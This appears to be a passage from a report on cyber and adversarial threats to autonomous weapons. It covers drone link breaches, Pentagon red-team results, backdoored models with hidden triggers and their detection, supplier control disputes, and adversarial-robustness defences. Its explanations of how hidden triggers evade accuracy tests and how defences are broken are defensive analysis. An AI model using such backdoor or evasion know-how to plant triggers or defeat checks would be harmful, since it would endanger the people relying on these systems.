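| Command link | Sends orders that the weapon accepts as its operator's | Weapons within reach of the opponent's signal or network |
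| Onboard software | Uses a programming flaw to change what the weapon does | Any weapon with the same flaw that the opponent can reach |
| Updates | Alters new software before the weapon receives it | Every weapon that installs the update |
| Captured hardware | Studies a lost weapon and uses what it reveals | Others of the same type, in later attacks |
| Training data | Teaches a model a hidden response | Every weapon that uses the model |
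| Supplier | Uses, steals or coerces the supplier's own access | Every system that the supplier can still change |

Strictly, corrupting training data is poisoning rather than takeover, but it too can give an opponent some control over what a weapon does later.

A command link needs both encryption and authentication, and it can have one without the other. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading messages, and authentication lets the weapon check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it.

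Captured hardware matters mainly for what an enemy can learn from it. A recovered munition might give them a copy of the weapon's model to practise against, as the Go researchers practised against KataGo. Designers can make the software hard to extract, but many of these weapons fly into enemy territory and some land there unexploded, so designers would be unwise to rely on the design staying secret.

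### Two drone incidents

In the best-known breach of a military drone's link, reported by *The Wall Street Journal* in December 2009, militants in Iraq used cheap commercial software to watch live video from US Predator drones, which transmitted it without encryption. US troops had found recordings of the video on a captured militant's laptop. Officials told the newspaper that the Pentagon had known about the weakness since the Bosnia campaign of the 1990s but had assumed that local opponents would not know how to exploit it. The officials had no evidence that anyone had taken control of a drone or interfered with its flight.

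Militants who watched the video could learn that US forces were observing them, but they could not use it to command the aircraft. The incident is better evidence about how institutions handle security weaknesses than about takeover. The Pentagon left a known weakness in place because it underestimated its opponents, and was then slow to fix it. *Wired* reported in October 2012 that more than half of the Predator and Reaper fleet still lacked fully encrypted video.

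The RQ-170 stealth drone that Iran obtained in 2011 and claimed to have spoofed is a more doubtful case. Iranian media first reported that Iran had shot it down. An Iranian engineer later told *The Christian Science Monitor* that specialists had cut the drone's communications and spoofed its satellite navigation. US officials blamed a malfunction. Even if the engineer's account is true, it describes only jamming and spoofing, because it doesn't mention anyone sending the drone a command that it accepted as its operator's.

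Iran benefited from the RQ-170 regardless of how it came down. In 2014 Iran displayed what it called a copy, and in 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials described as modelled on the RQ-170. Iran could have copied the airframe without recovering the software.

### What test teams did to US weapons

Much better evidence comes from teams that the Pentagon sends to attack its own weapons. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed tests done between 2012 and 2017 on weapons in the later stages of development. Nearly all the major programmes that had operational testing in those years had weaknesses that could have stopped them from doing their missions.

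A two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, where it could watch their screens and manipulate the system. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. The teams mostly used simple tools, and poor password management was a common problem. One weapon kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people with physical access.

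Operators often failed to notice the teams' intrusions. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately conspicuous. When a team rebooted one system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Another system's intrusion alarm worked but was always red, so its users had learned to ignore it. This makes attacks hard to count, because operators who mistake an attack for an ordinary crash will not report it.

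Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cyber test. They pointed to the security controls they had installed. Others objected that the tests were unrealistic because the testers had more access and information than an enemy would have. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that an enemy can spend months or years on an attack, while a test team typically gets days or weeks (one had only 41 hours), and that the extra information helps make up for the shorter time.

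Some of the teams defeated security controls with information and software that anyone could download, which weakens the officials' objection. However, a test that starts with inside access is better evidence of what an intruder could do once inside than of how often one would get in. GAO also chose its examples from individual test reports and warned that they do not apply to all weapons. Programmes could fix the problems before fielding, although in one case a new test found that only 1 of 20 known weaknesses had been corrected.

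The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) published the latest official figures in March, in the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The office rated 6 of 12 systems as survivable, 2 as partially survivable and 4 as not survivable. Weaknesses to cyber attack were the main reason systems fell short. Over the previous nine years, the office had rated only 30% of systems (40 of 132) as survivable.

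Twelve systems are too few to establish that the rise from 30% to 50% is progress. Even if they were a random sample, the results would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 79%. The 12 systems are also of different kinds, and the rating covers physical as well as cyber attacks.

DOT&E also reports that its red teams, which imitate enemy hackers, are finding it harder to get into military networks and stay there. This is the most encouraging public finding, but DOT&E adds that the teams need more resources, so their own limits may explain part of the change. In nine other assessments, teams tested physical security and found weaknesses at several sites that opened a way into military networks. DOT&E also warns that several missions now rely on the same cloud infrastructure, which concentrates the risks to them.

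Some networks and subsystems were off limits to the testers, and the results for particular weapons are usually classified. For example, the public report on the Tomahawk cruise missile mentions a cyber assessment of its control and planning software, but the result is in a classified report. Outsiders therefore know that cyber weaknesses remain common, but not which weapons have them or whether autonomous weapons are more or less secure than others.

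### Poisoned models and hidden triggers

An opponent who corrupts a learned model's training data, or the finished model, can leave a change that an inspector would not recognise. The model's behaviour depends on numbers, often millions of them. Nobody can read these the way an expert can in principle read the instructions in ordinary software.

Crude poisoning lowers a model's accuracy, and ordinary tests can detect that. A hidden trigger, also called a backdoor or trojan, is designed to leave accuracy alone. Let *f* be the model, *x* an ordinary image with correct label *y*, and *T*(*x*) the same image with the trigger added. The attacker wants

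*f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *t*

where *t* is a wrong answer that the attacker has chosen. A poisoned model might recognise tanks normally but label any tank with a certain marking as a civilian truck. An adversarial example exploits a weakness that the model already has, whereas a hidden trigger exploits one that the attacker put there.

Accuracy tests miss a trigger because the test images almost never contain it. Suppose that a pattern resembling the trigger appears by chance in one ordinary image out of a million. The probability that a test on 100,000 images includes no such pattern is

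(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Even if a trigger did appear in a test of 100,000 images, the mistake it caused would be hard to notice, because a model that is 95% accurate makes about 5,000 other mistakes. Testers also cannot try every possible trigger, because a patch of only 10 by 10 black or white squares has about 10³⁰ possible patterns.

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started the TrojAI programme in 2020 to find such triggers in finished models, because buyers often have no access to the training data. Its test rounds covered models for images, language and reinforcement learning, the method used to train many control policies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

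The research teams developed two main ways to find a trigger. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's internal numbers without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, provided that the tester has similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find a pattern that would cause the wrong answer. It takes much more computing but was arguably the more successful method in the programme's competitions, especially as models got larger.

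Neither can certify that a model is clean. A method that worked on images often failed on language unless it was substantially changed. The teams also found "natural trojans", weaknesses a model develops by itself when it learns a misleading shortcut, such as associating cows with grass. An opponent can exploit these too. Finding a trigger therefore helps a tester but does not prove that anyone planted it.

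When planted triggers are rare, most of a detector's alarms can also be false. Suppose one model in 1,000 contains a trigger, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. Fewer than 2% of the flagged models would contain a trigger. An armed force might still reject every flagged model for use in a weapon, even though most would be clean, but it could not treat each alarm as evidence of sabotage.

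Removing a trigger without damaging the model's normal performance is also an unsolved problem, according to Reese and colleagues. Existing methods can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be sure that nothing remains. The safest response may be to discard the model and train a new one on data the force trusts, if it has enough.

The programme's most pessimistic conclusion is about large language models, which Reese and colleagues call an unsolved security challenge because a trigger could be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation, and searching all the possibilities would take too much computing. This matters more for planning and command software than for the small detector in a munition, which is closer to the models on which weight analysis worked best. No armed force appears to have publicly reported a hidden trigger in a fielded weapon, but this is weak reassurance because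 an unused trigger may leave no visible sign.

### The supplier as a point of control

A supplier that hosts a model on its own computers or delivers its updates may be able, without breaking in, to change or switch off a system that soldiers depend on. An intruder who gains the supplier's access could do the same.

The June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, requires national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions lasting up to a year.

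The requirement covers what a supplier is able to do, whatever its intentions. That is the right test for security, because someone could steal a trustworthy company's access to a weapon's software or coerce the company into using it. But the memorandum allows agencies to meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means". A clause alone might deter the supplier from misusing its technical access, but it would leave that access in place for an intruder to use.

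Removing that access has a drawback, because updates also fix weaknesses. Officials on one weapon programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Longer testing gives a force more time to find a malicious update, but it also leaves known weaknesses open for longer.

Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* connects this requirement to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude AI models. The US military had used Claude in connection with operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

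Anthropic's contracts prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused. On 3 March, Hegseth determined that Claude presented a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

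The government's case rests largely on trust. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at a hearing in May, government lawyer Sharon Swingle argued there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", meaning further limits on military use. Judge Gregory Katsas suggested that the Pentagon could worry about the model's unpredictability even if it did not fear a "kill switch". Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

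On 25 September, Katsas and Rao upheld the decision, holding that the department had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the majority had accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic also says the ruling exposes US firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply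 Risk Ban* reports.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already considered a parallel designation under a different law. The judge called the government's record "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court found the designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the same law firm. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the full appeals court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

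The dispute combines several concerns that need different remedies. If a supplier limits how the military may use its product, the Pentagon can negotiate or buy from someone else. If a supplier can secretly alter a deployed model, the Pentagon can cut off its access. Neither step would make a model predictable. Axios points out that Claude is not the only opaque model, so a rival's model could also be unpredictable.

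The government reasonably argues that it cannot wait for a supplier to interfere during a war before acting, and Anthropic reasonably argues that openly refusing a contract term is different from sabotage. The courts are deciding what the law allows officials to do about a supplier they distrust, and their rulings are not technical findings about whether Anthropic could disable or alter a deployed model. The case also concerns a general-purpose model in the department's information systems, so it provides little direct evidence about the software inside a munition.

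### Whether autonomy reduces the risk

A remotely flown drone needs a working command link throughout its flight, while an autonomous one could stop accepting commands after launch. An opponent would then have much less opportunity to send it false orders in the air, which supporters of autonomy can fairly cite as an advantage, though a limited one.

A weapon that ignores orders is still exposed to most of the other routes of attack. Someone has to load its software, install its updates and enter its targets before launch, and an opponent could interfere with any of these steps. Autonomy also adds software and usually a learned model, which an opponent could poison. GAO warned that automation and network connections make weapons more vulnerable to cyber attack. It also warned that receivers for radio and radar signals can offer a way in, so a weapon that ignores orders but still uses sensors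 could be attacked through them.

The attacks that remain may also affect more weapons at once. Suppose a force launches 1,000 drones and an opponent has a 1% chance of taking over each one through its link, independently of the others. The opponent would probably capture about ten. Now suppose the drones have no links but share one model, with a 1% chance that it contains a trigger the opponent can use against all of them. The average loss is still ten drones, but the force would lose either none or all 1,000. A commander could plan for the first loss much more easily than the second.

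Cutting the link also prevents operators from recalling a weapon if they discover after launch that someone has altered its target list. Keeping a recall command avoids this problem, but an opponent who could forge the command could recall every weapon. That would usually be better than letting an opponent choose the targets, so a link that can only cancel an attack is safer than one that can also start or redirect it.

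Many autonomous weapons will still have a link, because commanders want to receive reports from them or be able to supervise them. These weapons have the risks of both the link and the added software. Autonomy reduces the risk of takeover only if designers remove or restrict the link and the force can protect the software and data the weapon depends on. No public test appears to have compared remotely controlled and autonomous versions of the same weapon against the same attackers, so it is unclear which is safer overall.

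## Defences and whether robustness is achievable

Many weaknesses that lead to takeover have known fixes, such as encrypting a link or changing a weak password. These fixes also protect learned models, because an intruder who cannot get into a weapon's computers cannot alter its video or copy its model. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, "probably most", adversarial attacks.

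But passwords can't stop a pattern painted on a truck, because it reaches the model through the camera. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that developers often cannot patch a learned model the way they patch ordinary software. There is no faulty line of code to correct. Researchers have proposed many other remedies. Of the 237 papers that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed, 115 are about defences, though only 33 of those concern autonomous systems.

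### Training on attacked images

The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while it is learning and teach it the right answers to the attacked images. Ordinary training looks for parameters *θ* that make the model's average loss *L* small, where the loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Adversarial training looks for parameters that keep the loss small even after an attacker has made the worst permitted change *δ* to each image:

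min over *θ* of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *θ*), *y*) ]

The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the most damaging change to the image, and the outer minimum represents the developer's choice of network weights to limit that damage. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, credits this formulation to Madry and colleagues. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training software approximates it by changing the image in several small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss. These steps make training much slower. Because the solution is approximate, the method guarantees nothing about any particular image, even within the limit *ε*. A better attack might find a change that the training missed.

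Researchers usually test defences on public collections of everyday pictures. The standard test on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack programs. These may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with ordinary ones. The table gives averages for the three tests that limit the change to each colour value.

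| Test | Largest change | Defended models | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack | Loss compared with ordinary models of the same or similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

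The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of unaltered pictures right, so the robust model makes nearly 13 times as many mistakes when nobody is attacking. Some of that gap comes from differences in the models' size and design. Bunzel tried to remove those differences in the last column of the table, but had to use a related design instead for about half of the models.

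Bunzel's entries end in 2024, so the record may have risen since. Work on smaller models shows no sudden jump. *Robust Alignment* (2026) lists established methods that reach about 81% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and 50% under attack. In November, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reported 50.45% accuracy under attack for a small network trained by a fast method. Without an added safeguard, the model's robustness collapsed in about half of the training runs. According to the paper, the training loss does not reveal this problem, so a developer who monitored only that number could end up with a defenceless model.

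*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) offers an explanation for why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. Image classifiers pick up patterns that help them recognise objects but that tiny changes can disrupt. Adversarial training makes a model stop relying on these patterns, so it loses the accuracy they provided. This explanation does not prove that the loss is permanent, and Bunzel finds that it has shrunk over the years.

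Results from driving software are worse than the benchmark records. MohajerAnsari and colleagues trained two conventional traffic-sign classifiers on attacked images, then tested them with shadows, a kind of attack not used in the training. The first model's accuracy under attack rose from 56% to 69%, but its accuracy on ordinary signs fell from 95% to 74%. The second model's accuracy rose from 23% to 60% under attack and fell from 96% to 68% on ordinary signs.

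Whether that is a good trade depends on how often attacks happen. If all mistakes are equally bad, the defence reduces the total number of mistakes only when the share of attacked images exceeds

ordinary accuracy lost / (ordinary accuracy lost + attacked accuracy gained)

For the first traffic-sign model this is 21 / (21 + 13), or about 62%, and for the second it is about 43%. For the best CIFAR-10 model it is only about 7%, because an undefended model gets almost every attacked picture wrong. In a weapon, however, some mistakes are worse than others. If attacks mostly make the model miss tanks, while ordinary mistakes sometimes make it classify buses as tanks, the defence could save some missions but put more bystanders at risk.

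The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) calls adversarial training valuable but insufficient by itself, because it generally needs examples of a failure in order to fix it. Talluri describes a test in which Dai and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths, against 16 defended models. When the attacker could choose the most damaging kind, the models did worse than random guessing. An opponent in the field can make that choice, and has no reason to stay within the limit the developers picked for training.

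### Detecting and cleaning suspicious inputs

Another approach is to detect tampering without changing the model. Sahu and colleagues, whose simulated cars drove badly when their cameras were disturbed, also built a detector for such disturbances. It compares overlapping views from three cameras, and each frame with the previous one, then classifies the input as normal or as one of three known kinds of interference. If it detects interference, the car could stop safely. Sahu and colleagues concede that an attacker could design stronger attacks to evade such detectors, but they doubt that this would be practical against a system running in real time. Their doubt is plausible if the attacker has to compute the attack on the spot, but less so if the attacker can study a copy of the detector for months beforehand.

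Most detectors are learned models and can fail on unfamiliar data. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that two detectors of printed patterns did much worse on pictures unlike their training data. If a munition withdraws at every alarm, as it might when its sensors disagree, an opponent can also protect a vehicle just by making the tampering obvious.

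A moving weapon can also view an object from more than one angle. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) describes a learned system that chooses new viewpoints and combines the resulting images. This suits a drone, which has to move anyway. The system still failed when a pattern covered the most informative part of an object, or when the object itself was unusual, such as a partly eaten apple. Damaged vehicles, which are common in war, might cause similar failures.

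Cleaning the image before classification has a poor record. MohajerAnsari and colleagues tried six simple defences, including image compression and random cropping, on their two traffic-sign models. Accuracy under attack improved in only two of the twelve cases, by about 1 and 2 points. *SMU-DDI Cyber Autonomy Range* (Young, Bigham and colleagues, 2022) shows three attacked pictures before and after a filter meant to remove the alteration. The filter restored the right label for a fire truck but not for a mobile home or a freight truck. It also caused the classifier to label the unaltered freight truck a school bus.

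### Certified robustness

A certificate proves that no change to a particular image, up to a stated size, can alter the model's label. The proof holds for any attack method, including those not yet invented.

Randomised smoothing, which according to Talluri was established as a source of certificates by Cohen and colleagues, works by voting. The software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and reports the label that the model gives most often. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Let *p*_A be the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the winning label, and *p*_B the probability for the runner-up. The winning label cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than

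*R* = (*σ*/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. The method works because a small alteration moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly compared with the cloud's width, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap, which limits how far the vote can shift.

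With *σ* = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01,

*R* = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

Now suppose that someone covers a patch of 100 by 100 pixels in a grey image, changing each pixel by 0.5. The size of that change is

√(100 × 100 × 0.5²) = √2,500 = 50

This is 43 times the guaranteed radius. The certificate would cover a change of 0.5 in each of five pixels, but not six. Adding more noise increases *R* only while the model can still recognise the picture. A radius of 50 with the same probabilities would need a *σ* of about 21.5, more than 20 times the range from black to white.

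The certificate also takes a lot of computing, because the software has to estimate *p*_A from samples. Showing with 99.9% confidence that *p*_A is at least 0.99 requires the model to classify 688 noisy copies and give every one the same label. Each frame needs its own certificate, so a camera running at ten frames a second would require nearly 7,000 classifications a second.

Other methods certify that a patch up to a stated size cannot change an image's label. They cover parts of the image in turn and check that the label stays the same. Patch attacks are closer to what a weapon would face, but a patch fills more of the image as the weapon approaches and may exceed the certified size.

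A certified label can still be wrong. If a model labels a bus as a tank, a certificate proves only that small changes to the image won't change that label. The software that computes certificates can also be wrong. Talluri cites work by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established verification programs.

### Checks that do not rely on learning

Designers can also surround a model with rules that they write themselves. If a radar measures an object's range and a camera measures the angle it fills, simple geometry gives its length:

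length ≈ range × angle = 1,000 metres × 0.012 radians = 12 metres

A tank's hull is roughly 7 metres long, so a rule could reject a 12-metre object classified as a tank, however confident the classifier was. Paint doesn't change an object's length, but the length estimate usually depends on the outline that a learned detector draws around the object, so a bad outline would also spoil the check. A truck of the right length or a full-size decoy would still pass.

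According to *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (2019), robustness is likely to come from larger systems in which engineers can use other models and data to check a learned model's output. Young and colleagues cite two US projects that take a similar approach. The Air Force Research Laboratory tested and verified explicit, readable rules on a detailed model of an F-16, and DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme combines neural networks with logical constraints.

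Engineers can sometimes prove that software follows a written rule for every possible input, for example that it never authorises an attack when the calculated position is outside a permitted area. The proof does not guarantee that the position is correct, because an opponent may have spoofed it.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) notes that automated systems built on hand-written if-then rules have been in use for decades, including in nuclear operations. But nobody has managed to write good rules for recognising a half-hidden tank in a photograph, which is why designers turned to learned models. Written rules can therefore reject a model's mistakes but cannot replace the model, and each rejection adds some risk of missing a real target.

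### Limits on where, when and what

The simplest protection is to restrict the circumstances in which a weapon may attack. The Department of Defense directive already ties each engagement to an intended time and area. Sahu and colleagues note that companies typically place similar limits on self-driving cars, restricting them to particular places or conditions.

These limits reduce the number of chances to make a mistake. If a weapon encounters *n* civilian vehicles and independently mistakes each one for a target with probability *p*, then

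P(at least one mistake) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p*, the chance of mistaking any one civilian vehicle for a target, is 0.001, a weapon that sees 200 such vehicles while searching a town has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake. On an empty road with two civilian vehicles, the chance is 0.2%. If an opponent's interference raises *p* to 0.05, a mistake in the town becomes almost certain, while the chance on the road is still under 10%. Restricting the weapon to areas with no civilians is the only defence that rules out these mistakes however bad the classifier is.

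How much protection each limit gives depends on how the designers enforce it. A rule that the weapon may attack only tanks is no better than the classifier that identifies tanks. A rule about where it may attack depends on its navigation system. A fuel limit is harder to defeat, because a munition with 20 minutes of fuel can't fly for longer even if an opponent has corrupted all of its software. The commander also has to know who is in the area, which can change as people move.

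Tight limits make a weapon less useful militarily. An opponent who learns where it may not attack can park vehicles there, and a weapon confined to empty roads is useless against vehicles in a town.

### How published defences kept failing

Researchers usually test a new defence against existing attacks, which were not designed to beat it. Many attacks follow the gradient, or slope, of the model's loss to find the input change that does the most damage. A defence can make the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness, without removing the model's errors. Researchers call this gradient masking. The attack then fails, and the defence gets an excellent score until an evaluator adapts the attack and finds the errors again.

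Talluri traces a series of such failures. Carlini and Wagner defeated defensive distillation, a well-known defence. Athalye and colleagues then broke seven of the defences presented at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2018. Two years later Croce and Hein, who assembled AutoAttack, re-tested more than 50 defended models. All but one were less accurate under attack than first reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. In 2025 Kassis and colleagues re-examined defences that use an image generator to clean each picture. The apparent protection collapsed once they calculated the slope and sampled the randomness correctly.

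Guo and colleagues designed an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Benchmark figures such as 75.28% are therefore upper limits on robustness, since a stronger attack can only lower them.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) states that every defence proposed up to then had eventually proved vulnerable, which is fair if "vulnerable" means that some attacks still succeed. Some defences are still useful, because some adversarially trained models have kept most of their accuracy through years of stronger attacks, and a correctly computed certificate cannot be broken within its stated radius. The defences that failed completely were mostly those that interfered with the attack program without correcting the model.

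### DARPA's GARD programme

DARPA's GARD programme was the largest public US effort on this problem. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described the field as "increasingly pessimistic" because models seemed much harder to defend than to attack. DARPA planned a four-year programme to develop a theory of why models are vulnerable, create defences against broad classes of attack, and build a realistic way to test those defences.

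DARPA set numerical goals. Let *N* be a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, *P* its accuracy under attack without a defence, and *M* its accuracy under attack with the new defence. The main score was

(*M* − *P*) / (*N* − *P*)

A score of 0 means the defence recovered nothing, and 1 means it recovered all the accuracy the attack had removed. The goals were above 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. The later phases also made the tests harder by adding sensors and giving attackers more knowledge. A score of 0.95 in realistic conditions would have been a breakthrough. By the same formula, adversarial training scores about 0.34 and 0.5 on the two traffic-sign models, and the best CIFAR-10 model scores about 0.76.

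DARPA does not appear to have published final scores against these goals. In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director of the office that ran GARD, said that the programme had "built state-of-the-art defenses", though a state-of-the-art defence can still fall far short of 0.95. He also said that it had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The programme was then winding down, with $10 million requested for fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025.

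The public record is clearer on what GARD built. DARPA's *GARD* lists Armory, a testbed for evaluating defences; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library of attacks and defences; APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patterns in real scenes; and training material from Google. The toolbox began outside the programme, and GARD's researchers developed it further (DARPA, 2021). These products do more for the third objective, testing, than for the goal of a general defence. They were still useful, because many defences had failed as a result of poor evaluation.

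GARD provides little direct evidence about weapons. The call excluded attacks on military systems and the use of military datasets, and researchers could use only published attacks. In Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*, a podcast interview, GARD's manager Bruce Draper doubted that any one defence could be "perfect forever" and hoped instead that developers would share new defences quickly as new attacks appeared.

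### The case against reliable resistance

The argument that no weapon relying on machine learning can be made reliably resistant to attack rests on three claims: exploitable errors always remain, a capable opponent can find them, and defenders fix them more slowly than opponents find new ones. If all three are true, an opponent will have a working attack much of the time. EFF, a US digital-rights group, recommends that militaries avoid machine learning that is exposed to enemy input until researchers understand the attacks and can defend against them better. Taken literally, that would rule out nearly all automatic target recognition.

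Harvard's Belfer Center holds that attacks exploit inherent limits of the algorithms that nobody can currently fix. In a 2019 research call, DARPA mentioned theoretical work suggesting that attacks on deep neural networks are inevitable. Benchmark results are consistent with this, since the best defended model still misclassifies a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images after a decade of research.

However, these limits may be specific to today's models rather than inherent to recognition. David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in IEEE Spectrum that the attacks that fool classifiers generally don't affect people. So human vision is some evidence that a much more robust recogniser is possible, although *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* speculates that researchers may one day find moving patterns that fool people too.

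The better reason to discount a perception system's errors under attack is that an opponent may be unable to cause them in the field. Zhang and colleagues at RAND argue that attacks designed to hide objects are hard to build and deploy, because the attacker needs a great deal of knowledge and often has no feasible way to deliver the attack. Their Jeep trial supports this mainly at long range. They add that an opponent often has cheaper and more effective methods that involve no adversarial pattern. This is a reason to worry less about adversarial patterns, but the weapon remains a concern because something as simple as a tarpaulin could also make it miss.

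### Secrecy and its limits

Danks thinks military opponents will find the errors because, unlike people in the everyday world, they have "the time, energy, and ability" to construct attacks. Weapons also tend to operate in places the enemy controls.

Keeping a weapon's model secret is the obvious defence, but secrecy gave a classifier very little protection in a small RAND test, and it is lost as soon as an enemy recovers an intact munition. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks as requiring a lot of knowledge, but that requirement protects a weapon only if its model stays out of enemy hands. The National Academies' emphasis on cyber defence depends on the same condition.

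Draper has instead defended openness by comparing the field with cryptography, where public scrutiny has exposed weak designs. The comparison is only partly convincing. A good cipher stays secure when everyone knows how it works, because its users need to hide only a short key, which they can replace quickly. A learned model has no such key. Its parameters are what an attacker most wants to know, and replacing them means training and testing a new model. It is sensible to publish methods of defence, but not a weapon's parameters.

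Opponents also have to learn whether a trick works, which is hard to do in battle. Suppose a munition normally hits 70% of the trucks it attacks. If a new paint scheme cuts that to 10%, an army would need to observe roughly seven attacks on painted trucks and seven on plain ones to have a good chance of noticing the difference. If the scheme cuts it only to 50%, the army would need to observe about 90 of each. Opponents may therefore miss small weaknesses for a long time, but one who happens on a severe weakness will probably know within days.

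AI may make it easier to search for weaknesses in defences. Talluri cites a 2025 study by Carlini and colleagues in which AI agents tried to break published defences by themselves. One agent broke 75% of the defences presented as simplified exercises but only 13% of those in the researchers' original code. A stronger model broke 21% of the defences in original code. Those models are more than a year old, and agents have since become far better at programming, so the figures probably understate what an opponent could automate now. Defenders can use the same agents to look for weaknesses before fielding a weapon.

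### Repair against discovery

CSET's warning about patching supports the claim that repairs come too late. The Go experiments fit this claim less well, because each repair was easy to make but too narrow to stop the next attack.

Those who favour rapid updating accept that there will be more attacks. Draper wants new defences to spread immediately to everyone who uses the shared tools, and Zhang and colleagues recommend support teams that can quickly detect and respond to threats against military AI. The benefit depends on two delays. If an opponent takes *d* days on average to find a new weakness after each repair, and the defender takes *r* days to notice it and field the next repair, the weapon is exposed for

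*r* / (*d* + *r*)

of the time. With *d* at 30 days, a force that repairs its weapons in a week is exposed 19% of the time, and one that takes 90 days is exposed 75% of the time. So the defender does not have to win every round, and shortening the delay helps even if new weaknesses never stop appearing.

Retraining is unlikely to account for most of the delay in updating a weapon's model. The force also has to notice that munitions are missing their targets for a new reason, collect images, test the new model and deliver it to units in the field. Skipping the tests would save the most time, but it could let through a new error or a malicious update. Rapid updating is therefore a more convincing defence for cheap drones that a force replaces every few weeks than for missiles that sit in storage for years.

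### Narrow uses and older weapons

Someone who accepts all three claims can still reply that reliability depends on the task. A ship's missile defence over open sea has to distinguish far fewer kinds of object than a drone over a city, and a decoy has to move like a missile to be mistaken for one. Engagement limits can similarly narrow a land weapon's task. This reply seems right, but it supports only particular uses of autonomous weapons, and a force under pressure will be tempted to use a weapon outside the conditions that justified it.

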